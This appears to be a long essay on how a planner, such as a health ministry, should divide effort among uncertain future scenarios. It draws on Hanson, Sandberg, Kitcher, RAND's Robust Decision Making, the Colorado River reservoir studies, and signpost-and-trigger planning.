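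Returns may also be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field and lower near its end. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. It found a square-root relation in new fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. Much scenario planning is closer to a new field, so this evidence favours giving likelier scenarios more than their proportional share, the opposite of what Hanson first claimed. However, counting contributors is an indirect way to measure progress, and a plan needs warehouses and trained nurses as well as research.

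Hanson's original claim is right in some settings. One is when the loss depends on how long a job takes. Suppose that each dedicated plan needs the same amount of work, and that the harm in each scenario is proportional to the time the plan takes to finish. If a plan receives share a of the staff, it takes 1/a as long as it would with all of them. The average delay is then

P_1 ÷ a_1 + P_2 ÷ a_2 + …

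The Graduate Descent blog post *Sqrt-biased sampling* solves the same problem for a forgetful cook who tries recipes at random to find one she made once before. The best policy is to choose each recipe in proportion to √P. Choosing in proportion to P is no faster than choosing evenly. If the residual counts as one scenario, either of those policies would take an average of 3 units of time, and the square-root policy would take about 2.8.

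The formula also assumes that delay can do unlimited harm, so it assigns some staff to every scenario, however unlikely. In a real pandemic the harm has a limit, and a plan finished after the pandemic ends is useless.

Hanson's claim can also be right when there is a limit to what effort can achieve. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's work on military searches for hidden objects. Koopman had assumed that the chance of missing the object falls exponentially with the effort used to search in the right place. Suppose each unit of planning effort similarly removes 18 percent of the harm that effort could still prevent in a scenario. If one scenario is twice as likely as another, it should get about 3.5 more units, if there are enough units to allow that. With only 3 units, the planner should put them all into the likelier scenario. With 5 units, the best split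 is about 4.2 and 0.8. With 20, it is about 11.7 and 8.3, which is more even than the two-to-one probabilities. So a planner with a lot of effort available has more reason to follow Hanson's original advice than one with little.

### When the probabilities are unreliable

Sandberg ran simulations with many randomly drawn probabilities. With two scenarios and reliable probabilities, splitting effort equally gave an average payoff of about 0.71. Favouring the likelier scenario raised the average to about 0.8 and beat the equal split 75 percent of the time. Putting nearly all the effort into the likelier scenario lost some of that gain, but the average fell only slowly.

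He had expected these results to support spreading effort across the scenarios, but they did not. The strongest point he found in favor of an equal split was that it limits regret, meaning how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. But he had given the planner in these simulations the true probabilities. When he gave the planner random guesses instead, an equal split became the best policy. A planner who concentrates effort based on random guesses is no more likely to pick the right scenario, and gets less from each unit of effort because of diminishing returns.

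Sandberg also tried averaging the true probabilities with random ones. The best policy was again to divide effort roughly in proportion to the square of each averaged probability. This result and the one for random guesses follow from the same rule. The average payoff depends on the planner's best estimate of each probability, after allowing for how unreliable the evidence is. When the probabilities are half random, the average is already that best estimate. When the evidence is pure noise, the best estimate is the same for every scenario, so squaring the estimates still gives equal shares.

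An official should therefore correct the probabilities before applying the rule. Suppose a forecasting model gives one scenario 80 percent and its only alternative 20 percent, but the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model is worthless, in which case the two are equally likely. The corrected probabilities are 65 and 35 percent. With square-root returns, the likelier scenario should get 78 percent of the effort, compared with 94 percent under the uncorrected probabilities.

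The official could also use part of the budget to improve the probability estimates. Sandberg modelled this by letting the planner first explore all the scenarios, which reduces the noise in the estimates, and then divide the remaining budget among them. He called the results "surprisingly inefficient". Exploration helped only when a modest effort taught the planner a lot. If the probabilities were hard to learn, it was best to skip exploration and divide the whole budget evenly among the plans.

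His case with two scenarios shows why the gains are small. An equal split gives 0.71 without any research, and perfect knowledge would raise the average to 0.81. But if the research uses a quarter of the budget, that average is multiplied by √0.75 and falls to 0.70, slightly less than the equal split gives.

This estimate depends on the square-root model and equal starting probabilities. The model leaves out the money that research could save by showing that a scenario is nearly impossible and doesn't need a large stockpile. Sandberg expects the case for research to be weaker if returns are logarithmic, and stronger if they diminish more slowly than the square root. In the end he sided with Hanson against clustering on favourite scenarios, mainly because there are so many possible futures and extra effort improves most forecasts very little.

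### Stakes

So far the work has been equally valuable in every scenario. When its value differs between scenarios, the official should replace P in the rule with P × V, where V is the value of a given amount of work if the scenario happens. Suppose work on influenza is worth twice as much as work on a coronavirus, because influenza would cause twice the preventable harm. With square-root returns and equal probabilities, influenza should get four times as much effort as the coronavirus. If the residual consists of twelve scenarios, the split becomes about 70 percent for influenza, 17 percent for the coronavirus and 13 percent for the rest.

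V measures what the work can achieve, so it may be low even for a terrible scenario. It is zero for a future with no pandemic, which needs no pandemic plan. If six of the twelve residual scenarios had no pandemic, and the stakes in the others were equal, the official would remove those six from the calculation, and A and B would each get about 42 percent of the planning effort.

Squaring also magnifies mistakes. If the official overestimates the stakes in one scenario by a factor of three, that scenario will get nine times as much planning effort, relative to the others, as it should. Estimates of extreme harm are especially likely to be this far wrong.

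By 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed him for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought effort should be roughly proportional to probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". But he was concerned that people cannot know how extreme a scenario's consequences are until they have explored it, so he recommended starting with the probabilities and adjusting for stakes later, and only tentatively.

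### Work that others have already done

Other organisations are usually preparing too. Universities, drug companies and other governments may have already done the easiest work on a scenario, which leaves less for the ministry to gain. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, call a problem *neglected* if few resources go to it. They look for such problems because early work on them often achieves a lot with little effort.

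In the rule, a should include everyone's effort. Suppose that others have put 30 units into influenza and 10 into coronaviruses, that the two scenarios are equally likely and serious, and that returns are logarithmic. The totals should then end up as close to equal as possible. A ministry with 10 units should put them all into coronaviruses, which brings the totals to 30 and 20. A ministry with 40 should put 10 into influenza and 30 into coronaviruses, which brings both totals to 40.

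In Hanson's example, ordinary AI gets 100 times as much attention as emulations. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of work would be worth 100 times as much on emulations as on ordinary AI, assuming in each case that the scenario it prepares for happens. Emulations should get the unit unless ordinary AI is more than 100 times as likely to come first. With square-root returns, the advantage is only √100 = 10, so ordinary AI should get the unit if it is more than 10 times as likely.

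At the ten-to-one odds of Hanson's bet, extra effort is therefore worth much more on emulations if returns are logarithmic, and equally valuable on either scenario if returns follow a square root. His correction to the post did not weaken his case for studying emulations, because that case required attention to be more unequal than the probabilities, and it still was on his figures.

A scenario is not worth working on just because it is neglected. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a single emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. It concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work, and that investing in them before AGI arrives is probably not cost-effective. If this is right, both P and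 V are low, and a hundredfold gap in attention may not make up for that. Hanson could still have been right to write his book, since a scenario with a 9 percent chance usually does not happen.

The ministry should count other people's work only if it could use the results. It cannot rely on a foreign stockpile if the foreign government would keep the drugs for its own citizens. The ministry should also consider work that others may do later. Cotton-Barratt points out that if one group does not do a piece of research now, another will often do it later, so the value of doing it now comes from having the results sooner. For the ministry, that value is large if a pandemic may come before anyone else does the work.

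### Start-up costs

The rule gives every possible scenario some effort, but a very small effort may achieve nothing. A team needs time to learn about a pathogen before it can write a useful plan, and a factory that is 2 percent built makes no vaccine.

Suppose that the first 5 percent of the budget spent on any scenario only covers start-up costs, and that returns grow with the square root of any spending beyond that. In the example with twelve residual scenarios, each of the twelve was to get 2.3 percent, which would now achieve nothing. If the official covered all fourteen scenarios anyway, start-up costs would take 70 percent of the budget and the average payoff would be 0.18. Covering only A and B would reduce start-up costs to 10 percent and raise the payoff to 0.27. If start-up costs were 1 percent per scenario, it would still be best to cover all fourteen. The official should drop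 all twelve small scenarios once start-up costs exceed about 3 percent of the budget per scenario.

A scenario dropped in this way may still be likely enough to matter. A larger ministry might be right to plan for it, since the same start-up cost would be a smaller part of its budget.

Hanson accepted that some topics need a critical mass of people, but saw little evidence of this for future scenarios, and said returns fell sharply even in his own work on the book. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he suggested that if a hundred books about future scenarios are worth writing, then one is worth writing about every scenario with at least a 1 percent chance. This follows if returns to effort are logarithmic. With square-root returns, a scenario's share also depends on the probabilities of the others. If one scenario had a 50 percent chance and fifty others had 1 percent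 each, each of the fifty would get about one twenty-fifth of a book. That is too little to be of much use, so it would be better to choose a few of the fifty or none.

A scenario may also need more than one planner for the work on it to be useful. *Why Does Research Clump?*, a reply to Hanson by a historian of the ancient world, gives reasons other than fashion for researchers to gather around the same topic. Most people find it hard to see the weaknesses in their own ideas, so progress is much more likely when others criticise them. On a topic that attracts one serious contribution every 20 years, the last contributor may have forgotten the details by the time anyone replies. A ministry that gave each of its analysts a different scenario would have the same problem, because nobody would know enough to find the mistakes in a colleague's plan.

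### When individuals should specialise

When a ministry divides its effort among scenarios, its analysts should usually divide their own time differently. Suppose that ten analysts have a year to work on A and B, and that each needs three months to learn about a scenario before being useful. If every analyst works on both, they spend 60 of their 120 months learning, leaving 60 for planning. If five specialise in each scenario, the ministry still covers both, but the analysts spend only 30 months learning and have 90 left for planning. If the value of planning grows with the square root of the time spent on it, the extra time raises that value by about 22 percent.

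Specialising this way requires some people to work on a scenario they think less likely. The philosopher Philip Kitcher explored the same problem in science in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between two theories of burning. The evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April, when one experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession soon moves from one to the other. Each chemist has made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better to keep some chemists working on each theory.

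Kitcher then supposes that chemists have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule, and that each method's chance of success levels off exponentially as more people use it. In an example with invented numbers, unlimited effort would give the first method a 60 percent chance and the second a 30 percent chance, and at most one can succeed. Each chemist who joins a method closes 18 percent of the gap between its current chance and its maximum. If ten chemists all use the better method, they have a 52 percent chance of finding the structure. If seven use it and three use the other, the chance rises to 59 percent. With only three chemists, all should use the better method.

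The result changes if a method needs many people before it makes much progress. Kitcher also considers returns that rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose each method needs all ten chemists to reach its full chance of success, which is 60 percent for the better method and 30 percent for the other. Putting five chemists on each would give the community a 45 percent chance, while putting all ten on the better method would give it 60 percent. By the same reasoning, a small ministry that must do a lot of initial work on each scenario should put all its analysts on one, even if another is almost as likely.

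Kitcher gives continental drift as a real example of useful stubbornness. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Geologists now accept that continents move. The example is only suggestive, because many people have also stubbornly defended ideas that failed, and it does not show how many people should have worked on each idea.

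A person choosing what to work on needs to know what others are doing. Suppose 100 people study one scenario and one person studies another, the first scenario is ten times as likely, and returns to effort on each are logarithmic. The best division is then about 92 and 9, so eight people should switch. If fifty read the same argument about neglected scenarios and all switch, the division will be 50 and 51, and the likelier scenario will be the neglected one. Someone who is the only person working on any of the scenarios should divide their own time among them, unless getting started on each takes so much effort that dividing it would be wasteful.

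*We can do better than argmax*, a post about priorities in effective altruism, proposes that the community put some people on its second- and third-ranked options even if everyone agrees on the ranking. The community would divide people using softmax, which gives better options larger shares. A temperature setting controls how even the shares are, and the community would lower it as it learned more. The post's reasons include diminishing returns, uncertainty, the limited supply of mentors and the top option being a poor fit for most people. But someone has to choose the temperature, whereas P^(1/η) at least ties the division to an estimate of how fast returns diminish.

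Nobody has to direct this division of effort if the rewards encourage people to spread out. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains scientists' habit of giving all the credit to the first discoverer as a way to spread researchers among research programmes. A newcomer to a crowded programme has little chance of being first, so they may do better to join a less promising one with fewer researchers.

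Analysts in a ministry usually have no such reward. If their managers promote the people whose scenario came true, ambitious analysts will prefer the most likely scenario, even if many colleagues already work on it. Managers would do better to assign people to scenarios themselves and judge each plan by whether it would have worked had its scenario occurred.

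## Measures that work in many futures, and cover for the residual

The health ministry could look for one strategy that gives acceptable results in many futures, instead of dividing its budget among separate plans for particular futures. It might spend the money on general measures such as hospital beds, masks, laboratories and broadly trained staff.

### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method for finding such strategies. It grew out of an argument there about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged the colleagues who ran the simulations to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model that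 could not predict the war might still have helped the British decide which forces to bring.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast RDM with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts agree on a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. If the experts cannot agree, the decision stalls. If they agree on a wrong forecast, the plan may fail. An RDM analysis starts from a plan and works backward to the futures in which it would fail:

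1. Frame the decision. The planners list their goals, the actions open to them and the main uncertainties, and choose a model that connects these.
2. Run each candidate strategy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.
3. Score the results, often by the regret of each strategy in each future.
4. Find out what the futures in which a strategy fails have in common. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
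5. Change the strategy to deal with those futures, and test it again.
6. Compare the strategies that remain, including their costs and the weaknesses they still have.

People with different views of the future discuss the comparison and decide how much protection they want to pay for, rather than leaving the choice to the computer.

### A regret table

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any pandemic causes a loss of 100 if the ministry has not prepared. A dedicated programme for either influenza or a coronavirus costs 10 and reduces the loss by 80 in a pandemic of that disease. A general programme of beds, masks and staff also costs 10 and reduces the loss by 45 in any pandemic. The general programme needs the same staff as the dedicated ones, so the ministry cannot run it alongside them.

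Each cell of the table gives the total loss, including the cost of the programme, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | Influenza | Coronavirus | Other pandemic | No pandemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 (70) | 100 (70) | 100 (35) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Influenza programme | 30 (0) | 110 (80) | 110 (45) | 10 (10) | 80 |
| Coronavirus programme | 110 (80) | 30 (0) | 110 (45) | 10 (10) | 80 |
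| Both dedicated programmes | 40 (10) | 40 (10) | 120 (55) | 20 (20) | 55 |
| General programme | 65 (35) | 65 (35) | 65 (0) | 10 (10) | 35 |

In an influenza pandemic, the best choice leads to a loss of 30 and the general programme to a loss of 65, so the general programme's regret is 35. This is its maximum regret in any column, and no other choice has a lower maximum. An official who follows the *minimax regret* rule, which picks the choice with the lowest maximum regret, would therefore take the general programme.

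The table also shows that the general programme is weakest against the two pandemics the ministry has already described. Suppose the official adds contracts that reserve factory space for influenza drugs and coronavirus vaccines. These cost 4 more and raise the loss prevented in each of those pandemics from 45 to 60. The total losses become 54, 54, 69 and 14, and the largest regret falls from 35 to 24.

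Adding contracts to the general programme can reduce the average loss as well as the worst-case loss. If the chance of no pandemic is 50 percent and the chance of another pathogen is 10 percent, the average loss is 38 with both dedicated programmes, 37.5 with the general programme and 35.5 with the general programme plus contracts.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

A table with thousands of columns is too large to read, so analysts use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common. A common algorithm starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly removes groups in which failures are rare. The remaining futures can be described briefly, for example as those in which "rainfall falls by more than 10 percent".

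A good description fits most of the failures and few of the successes. Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 200 futures, and the description fits 100 futures, 90 of which are failures. It then fits 75 percent of the failures (90 of 120), and 90 percent of the futures it fits are failures. A longer description might score better on both measures but would be harder to use.

Lempert and colleagues applied RDM to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a 25-year plan that called for 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water but did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. In nearly 120 of them, its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

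Six factors varied between the futures, but high costs came from a combination of three: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water by more than expected. If only one or two of these happened, the plan did reasonably well. Managers who tested one factor at a time could have missed the problem.

Scenario discovery can also reveal an assumption that determines a policy conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress debated and then renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay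 these owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption reversed the agencies' conclusion.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. In 2010 the seven American states that share it began a study of the next 50 years with the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams. RAND helped them use robust decision making (RDM). They combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures, and simulated each of them month by month until 2060.

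One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the country, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Scenario discovery showed that current management was likely to miss this goal if the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Both conditions had occurred in the historical record.

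The planners then tested four packages of measures, each of which added measures only when the lakes or the river fell below set levels. In futures with a declining river, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

*New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists water conservation in cities and on farms, and groundwater desalination, as measures that were useful in most futures. It places ocean desalination and groundwater banking, which stores water underground for later use, among the further options for futures that need more investment. The states could therefore begin with conservation and groundwater desalination while still disagreeing about how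 dry the future would be.

Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, later compared the regret of several strategies. Keeping current management did badly in dry futures, and carrying out every measure did badly in wet ones because it meant paying for water that nobody needed. Strategies that added measures as conditions worsened did reasonably well across the range, though they led to too little spending in some of the driest futures and too much in some of the wettest.

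Bloom also asked how likely a bad future would have to be before the states should prefer a stronger policy. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) shows the resulting map. One axis gives the probability of a severe decline in the river's flow, and the other the probability that flows stay the same or increase. Each point stands for one set of beliefs, and the region it falls in shows the best strategy for someone who holds them. Current management is best for people confident that the river will not decline. But if a severe decline has a probability of about 30 percent or more, even the full set of measures is probably not enough, and the states would need to consider water pricing, water markets and new technologies.

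This step again requires probabilities, but much less precise ones than a forecast would give. Two state officials who put the chance of a severe decline at 5 and 20 percent may both be able to support the same strategy. If their estimates are 20 and 40 percent, the disagreement affects which strategy to choose. The threshold rule for dedicated plans works the same way.

The health official can use the regret table to work out when each option is better. If influenza and a coronavirus each have a 20 percent chance, the two dedicated programmes are better than the general one when the chance of a pandemic from another pathogen is below about 9 percent. If the general programme includes the factory contracts, this threshold falls to about 4 percent. The choice therefore depends on the residual, the part of the list that people are most likely to underestimate.

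### What happened on the river

The rules for Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used similar methods when it had to replace them. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that the Bureau avoided probabilities because experts disagree on how likely each kind of future is, and because an estimate of risk can change a great deal with the set of river flows that analysts choose. The Bureau instead defined robustness as the percentage of simulated futures in which an option meets a goal.

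The table gives results from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), a draft study that tested each option in 1,200 futures. The goal was for each lake to stay above a safety level every month, set slightly above the level at which its dam can no longer generate electricity.

| Option | Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead stays above 975 feet |
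|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20% | 25% |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 58% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 75% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 79% |
| Supply Driven, cuts by priority | 24% | 71% |
| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 24% | 80% |

The best option for Lake Mead is one of the worst for Lake Powell, because it releases more water from Lake Powell. Under that option, both lakes stay above their threshold levels in at most 24 percent of the futures. Under the Maximum Operational Flexibility option, both stay above them in at least 66 percent, since Lake Powell fails in 13 percent and Lake Mead in 21 percent. This protection requires large cuts in water deliveries. In the driest group of futures, even the two most protective options leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in more than half of all months.

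The Bureau of Reclamation chose the futures to cover a wide range of conditions, so these percentages are not probabilities. The conditions under which an option fails are easier to interpret. The Supply Driven option is likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought has an average flow below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The average from 2012 to 2021 was 11.8 million. The Bureau's conclusion that this option can reasonably be expected to fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past is itself a rough judgement of probability.

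Despite the analysis, the states had not agreed on long-term rules when the Bureau of Reclamation completed the study in July, according to its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026). Gardner (2026), in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, reports that both lakes fell to record lows in August and that the river's flow since 2000 has been about 20 percent below its twentieth-century level. Later that month the government adopted operating rules for only two years, within a ten-year framework, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

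The lakes might have fallen further without the earlier study, though nobody can measure by how much. Analysts using RDM identified the dangerous conditions years in advance. But the stronger strategies required someone to accept less water, and better analysis could not determine who should.

### When a robust strategy exists

A robust strategy is easiest to find when a mistake in one direction does much less harm than a mistake in the other. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes a study that compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. The tax alone was only slightly better in futures where new technologies spread easily or climate change did little damage, and it was often much worse in the others. The subsidies also ended automatically once a technology had clearly succeeded or failed,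 which limited the cost of backing the wrong one.

It also helps to have many ways to hedge, that is, to limit the damage from being wrong. Lempert recommends robust decision making (RDM) for problems with deep uncertainty and many ways to hedge. When there are few, a planner can run thousands of simulations and still find no strategy that does well enough.

One reason for this is that some responses are highly specialised. In the regret table, the general programme prevents 45 units of harm in any pandemic, and its average loss is slightly lower than the two dedicated programmes'. If it prevented 44, the averages would be equal. If it prevented 20, its average loss would be 50, the same as doing nothing, while the dedicated programmes' would still be 38. Spare beds and masks may slow a pandemic, but they cannot replace a vaccine that works against only one virus. The more the ministry depends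 on such specialised products, the stronger the case for separate plans.

Planning is harder when two futures call for opposite responses, because the planner may be unable to prepare for both. A reservoir should be nearly full before a drought and nearly empty before a flood. Suppose it holds 100 units of water, a drought would use 70 units, and a flood would bring 70. If the manager keeps it half full, it will be 20 units short in a drought and overflow by 20 in a flood. This compromise is sensible if small shortages and overflows do little harm. If any overflow would destroy the town below and any shortage would ruin its farms, the compromise fails in both futures, and the manager would do better to protect fully against one. A separate plan for each future helps only if a forecast comes early enough for the manager to release or store water.

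### Where robust methods disagree

"Acceptable in many futures" can be defined in several ways, and the best programme in the regret table depends on the definition. Under the minimax regret rule, the general programme ranks above the two dedicated ones. Another common rule counts the futures in which regret stays below a limit. If the limit is 20, the two dedicated programmes meet it in three of the four futures and the general programme in only two, so the dedicated programmes rank higher. If the limit is 35, the general programme meets it in all four.

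Counting futures also brings back the problem of how to divide the list. Suppose the official splits "other pandemic" into three columns, one for each of three pathogens. With a limit of 20, the dedicated programmes now meet it in three of six columns and the general programme in four. The split alone has changed the ranking. Using thousands of computer-generated futures does not remove this problem, because someone still decides how many should be dry, warm or crowded. Planners should check whether a strategy keeps its rank when they change the mix of futures. At Lake Mead, the difference between 80 and 79 percent is too small to rely on.

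Methods also differ in when they consider robustness. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three versions of RDM on a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. Too much can change the lake permanently. The first version looks for the best policies in one reference future and then tests them in many others. The second repeats the search in several futures where those policies failed. The third looks from the start for policies that do well across a set of futures.

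The more the search took robustness into account, the more robust the policies it found, and the worse they did in the individual reference futures. Researchers call this loss the "price of robustness". Policies that the town could adjust over time were more robust but did not reduce the loss. Bartholomew and Kwakkel prefer the second method as a practical compromise that needs a reasonable amount of computing. The problem was stylised, so the size of the loss may be quite different for a real ministry.

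Some evidence suggests that the way analysts present uncertainty affects people's choices. Lempert describes an experiment by Gong and colleagues, who asked participants to manage a fishery. Only 5 percent of the available options held up in the worst cases. Participants given a set of scenarios chose robust options more often, and paid more attention to bad outcomes, than those given forecasts. This shows that scenarios can make people more cautious. Whether people should be more cautious depends on how likely the bad outcomes are and what they would give up by being so.

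### Covering the residual

Simulated futures combine only factors that somebody thought to include in the model, so the residual also contains events outside the model. A planner cannot write a dedicated plan for these events, but can prepare for needs that many different emergencies share.

The threshold rule explains why this can be worthwhile. Suppose again that the residual consists of twelve scenarios at 5 percent each, all below the 8 percent threshold for a dedicated plan. Their combined probability is 60 percent, so a general measure that costs 4 and helps in all twelve needs to prevent a loss of only 4 ÷ 0.6 = 6.7 in each to break even. If six of them are peaceful futures in which the measure is useless, it has to prevent a loss of 13.3 in each of the other six. These figures don't include any benefit against influenza or a coronavirus.

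A shared reserve can also be smaller when the scenarios are incompatible. Suppose that each of six possible emergencies would require 1,000 specially trained nurses. Separate teams would need 6,000 people, although at most one team would be used. If nurses with broader training were only half as effective, 2,000 of them could cover whichever emergency came. This advantage shrinks if emergencies can overlap. Two at once would require 4,000 broadly trained nurses, and a planner who had assumed the scenarios were incompatible would have only 2,000.

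A reserve can be money, goods, staff or spare capacity. Money is the most flexible, but it takes time to turn into anything else, and a ministry may find nothing to buy when every country wants masks in the same week. A warehouse of masks is ready at once but useless in a flood. Planners therefore need some reserves they can use immediately, and can keep the rest as money for needs that develop more slowly.

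The Inland Empire agency's plan gives some evidence of what flexibility can achieve. RAND tested a version with the same first steps, but with a review every five years and extra measures if the gap between supply and demand became too large. In simulations, this reduced the number of high-cost futures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency finally chose to add more recycling and store more surplus water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25, so the reviews alone would have achieved most of the improvement. RAND lacked good cost data for the additions and ranked them by how difficult they would be to carry out, so the study does not show how much it would cost to avoid each high-cost future.

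A reserve can run out unless it has a rule for refilling it that people follow even when there is no emergency. Water stored in Lakes Mead and Powell let farms and cities keep drawing through a quarter of a century of drought, but withdrawals and evaporation exceeded inflow from the river. By August 2026, according to the Department of the Interior, the lakes' combined contents were at their lowest since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. Users had come to depend on the stored water in ordinary years, which left less for an even drier period.

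### All-hazards and capabilities-based planning

Emergency managers combine general measures with separate plans in *all-hazards planning*. A city writes one basic plan for tasks that arise in most emergencies, such as warning, moving and sheltering people, and deciding who is in charge. It then adds short supplements, rather than full plans, for hazards with special needs, such as a chemical leak or an epidemic.

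This arrangement can make it worthwhile to prepare separately for more scenarios. Suppose half of the influenza plan's cost of 4 pays for command and communications that a basic plan already provides, and the basic plan also prevents 10 of the 50 units of harm. The influenza supplement then costs 2 and prevents a further 40, so its threshold is 5 percent instead of 8. But the arrangement can hide gaps if officials assume that a good evacuation plan will help in an epidemic that requires people to stay at home.

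Armed forces have a similar approach called *capabilities-based planning*. Paul Davis, a defence analyst at RAND, set out an influential version in 2002. In the 1990s the Pentagon had judged its forces largely by whether they could fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard opponents. Davis objected to relying on a few fixed scenarios, because a force can do well in those and fail when a detail changes. For example, an army that needs 10 days to reach a battlefield would pass a test that assumes 14 days of warning but fail if the warning were cut to 7.

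Davis's planners begin with a task, such as stopping an invading army before it reaches a capital. They vary the warning time, enemy size, allied help and other conditions, and look for the combinations in which the force fails. Then they compare ways to prevent those failures, such as faster transport or equipment stored near the likely battlefield. The method resembles RDM, and both draw on RAND's long experience with military planning under uncertainty.

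Davis also insisted that planners choose within a budget. Without that limit, a list of desirable capabilities can grow until it includes everything, and the military objection to defending everything applies again. The approach still uses some scenarios, because someone has to decide which tasks matter and whether seven days of warning is plausible but one day is not. It is also hard to show that capabilities-based planning has produced better armed forces, because nobody can observe how a force planned differently would have fought.

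### Telling useful flexibility from vague readiness

People can defend almost any spending as flexible, especially when it is meant for dangers that nobody has described. A planner can test such claims by asking what the measure would do, on what scale and how soon. "A flexible workforce" is too vague to test, but a ministry can run an exercise to check whether 200 nurses can move to intensive care within five days, and it may find that only 80 arrive.

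The people who designed a measure are poor judges of how it will handle surprises, because they chose it with certain emergencies in mind. The carbon tax study ended with a computer search for futures that would overturn its conclusion, using factors not examined earlier. The search found none. The health official can run a similar test by asking outsiders to describe ten emergencies that the ministry has not seen. If the existing plans fail in seven of them, but in only three once the nurses are added, the nurses provide real flexibility. If the number of failures stays at seven, the nurses provide very little flexibility for the money.

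The official should also find out what could stop the measure from working when it is needed. Nurses may need a licence to work in another region, or a minister's signature before they can leave their usual jobs. Masks expire, and staff forget skills they never practise. If the ministry budgets only for the initial purchase, the masks in its reserve may have expired by the tenth year.

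## Watching which future is arriving and changing the plan

The health ministry may now have an influenza plan, a coronavirus plan and a reserve of beds and masks. As evidence arrives, the official can move money toward the plans that still look useful and stop paying for others, instead of funding all of them for ten years.

Watching for evidence and changing the plan works better if the ministry makes some decisions before the evidence comes. A *signpost* is an observable event that makes one scenario more likely relative to the others. A *trigger* is a level of a signpost, set in advance, at which the ministry takes a specific action. For example, if the signpost is farm workers catching a new influenza strain, the trigger could be 30 infected workers, at which point the ministry orders a vaccine.

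### Choosing and reading signposts

A useful signpost is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Newspaper articles about pandemics are a poor signpost because they would appear in any future. Suppose the official watches for an influenza strain that spreads from poultry to farm workers in several countries within two years. The official gives this a 60 percent chance in A (influenza), 10 percent in B (a coronavirus) and 20 percent in the residual. These figures are invented, but the chance could be lowest in B because a coronavirus pandemic might come first, and the resulting travel restrictions would slow influenza too.

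Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The official multiplies each scenario's old probability by the chance of seeing the signpost in that scenario, then divides each result by the sum of the results, here 0.26.

| Scenario | Before | Chance of signpost | Product | After seeing it | After two years without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: influenza | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 46% | 11% |
| B: coronavirus | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8% | 24% |
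| Residual | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 46% | 65% |

The residual was originally three times as likely as A, but the signpost is three times as likely to appear in A, so once it appears the two are equally likely. An official who sold the beds and masks to buy more antivirals would have a 54 percent chance of facing a future other than A without those beds and masks. A general measure that costs 4 and helps throughout the residual now needs to prevent a loss of 8.7 there to break even, up from 6.7. This slightly weakens the case for the measure, but any use it has against influenza is now more valuable.

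The last column shows that the absence of a signal is also evidence. Two years without a signal would cut the probability of A to 11 percent, which is still above the 8 percent threshold for the influenza plan.

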